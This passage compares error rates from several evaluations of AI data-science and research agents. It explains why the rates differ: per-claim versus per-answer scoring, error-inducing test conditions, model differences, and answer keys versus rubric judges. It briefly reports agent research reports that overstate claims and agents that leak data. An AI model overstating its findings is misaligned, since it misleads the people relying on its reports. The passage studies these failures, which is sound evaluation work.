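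The rates measure different things. The DS-STAR audit marks each run's one final answer right or wrong, while a single exaggerated sentence puts a whole research report among the 78.1%. If a report makes 30 claims and each has an independent 5% chance of being overstated, the chance of at least one overclaim is 1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%. A 5% error rate per claim could therefore produce a higher figure than a 42% rate of wrong answers.

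Some of the tests also deliberately included conditions likely to cause errors. Ziming Luo and colleagues swapped the test scores, and Bao and colleagues left out the prediction time and supplied columns that cause data leakage. Their rates apply to those conditions, which may be rare in ordinary work. The DS-STAR audit used existing benchmark tasks instead.

Differences between models can be as large as differences between kinds of error. DS-STAR answered about twice as many of the hard financial questions correctly with Gemini 2.5 Pro as with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The astrophysics and selection studies used much older models than the leakage study, so their error rates are probably higher than a current model's would be. The leakage study used one of the strongest models available, so the age of the model doesn't explain its leakage rate.

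An answer key can count a defensible alternative as an error, as P-Bench's probably does for some easy tasks, while results from a rubric depend on how the evaluators instruct the judge. Of the seven rates, the one from mostly open questions is also the only one from a general rubric. That rate could be high because of the questions, the judge's quota of issues or the agents themselves, and comparing the rates can't separate these causes.

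Comparisons within one evaluation avoid most of these problems if only one condition changes. On the same data, GPT-6 Astra stopped leaking when the instructions gave the prediction time, and CMBAgent scored much higher on the same tasks when it could read the documentation. These comparisons show what reduced an error in that setting, though the rates may not apply elsewhere.
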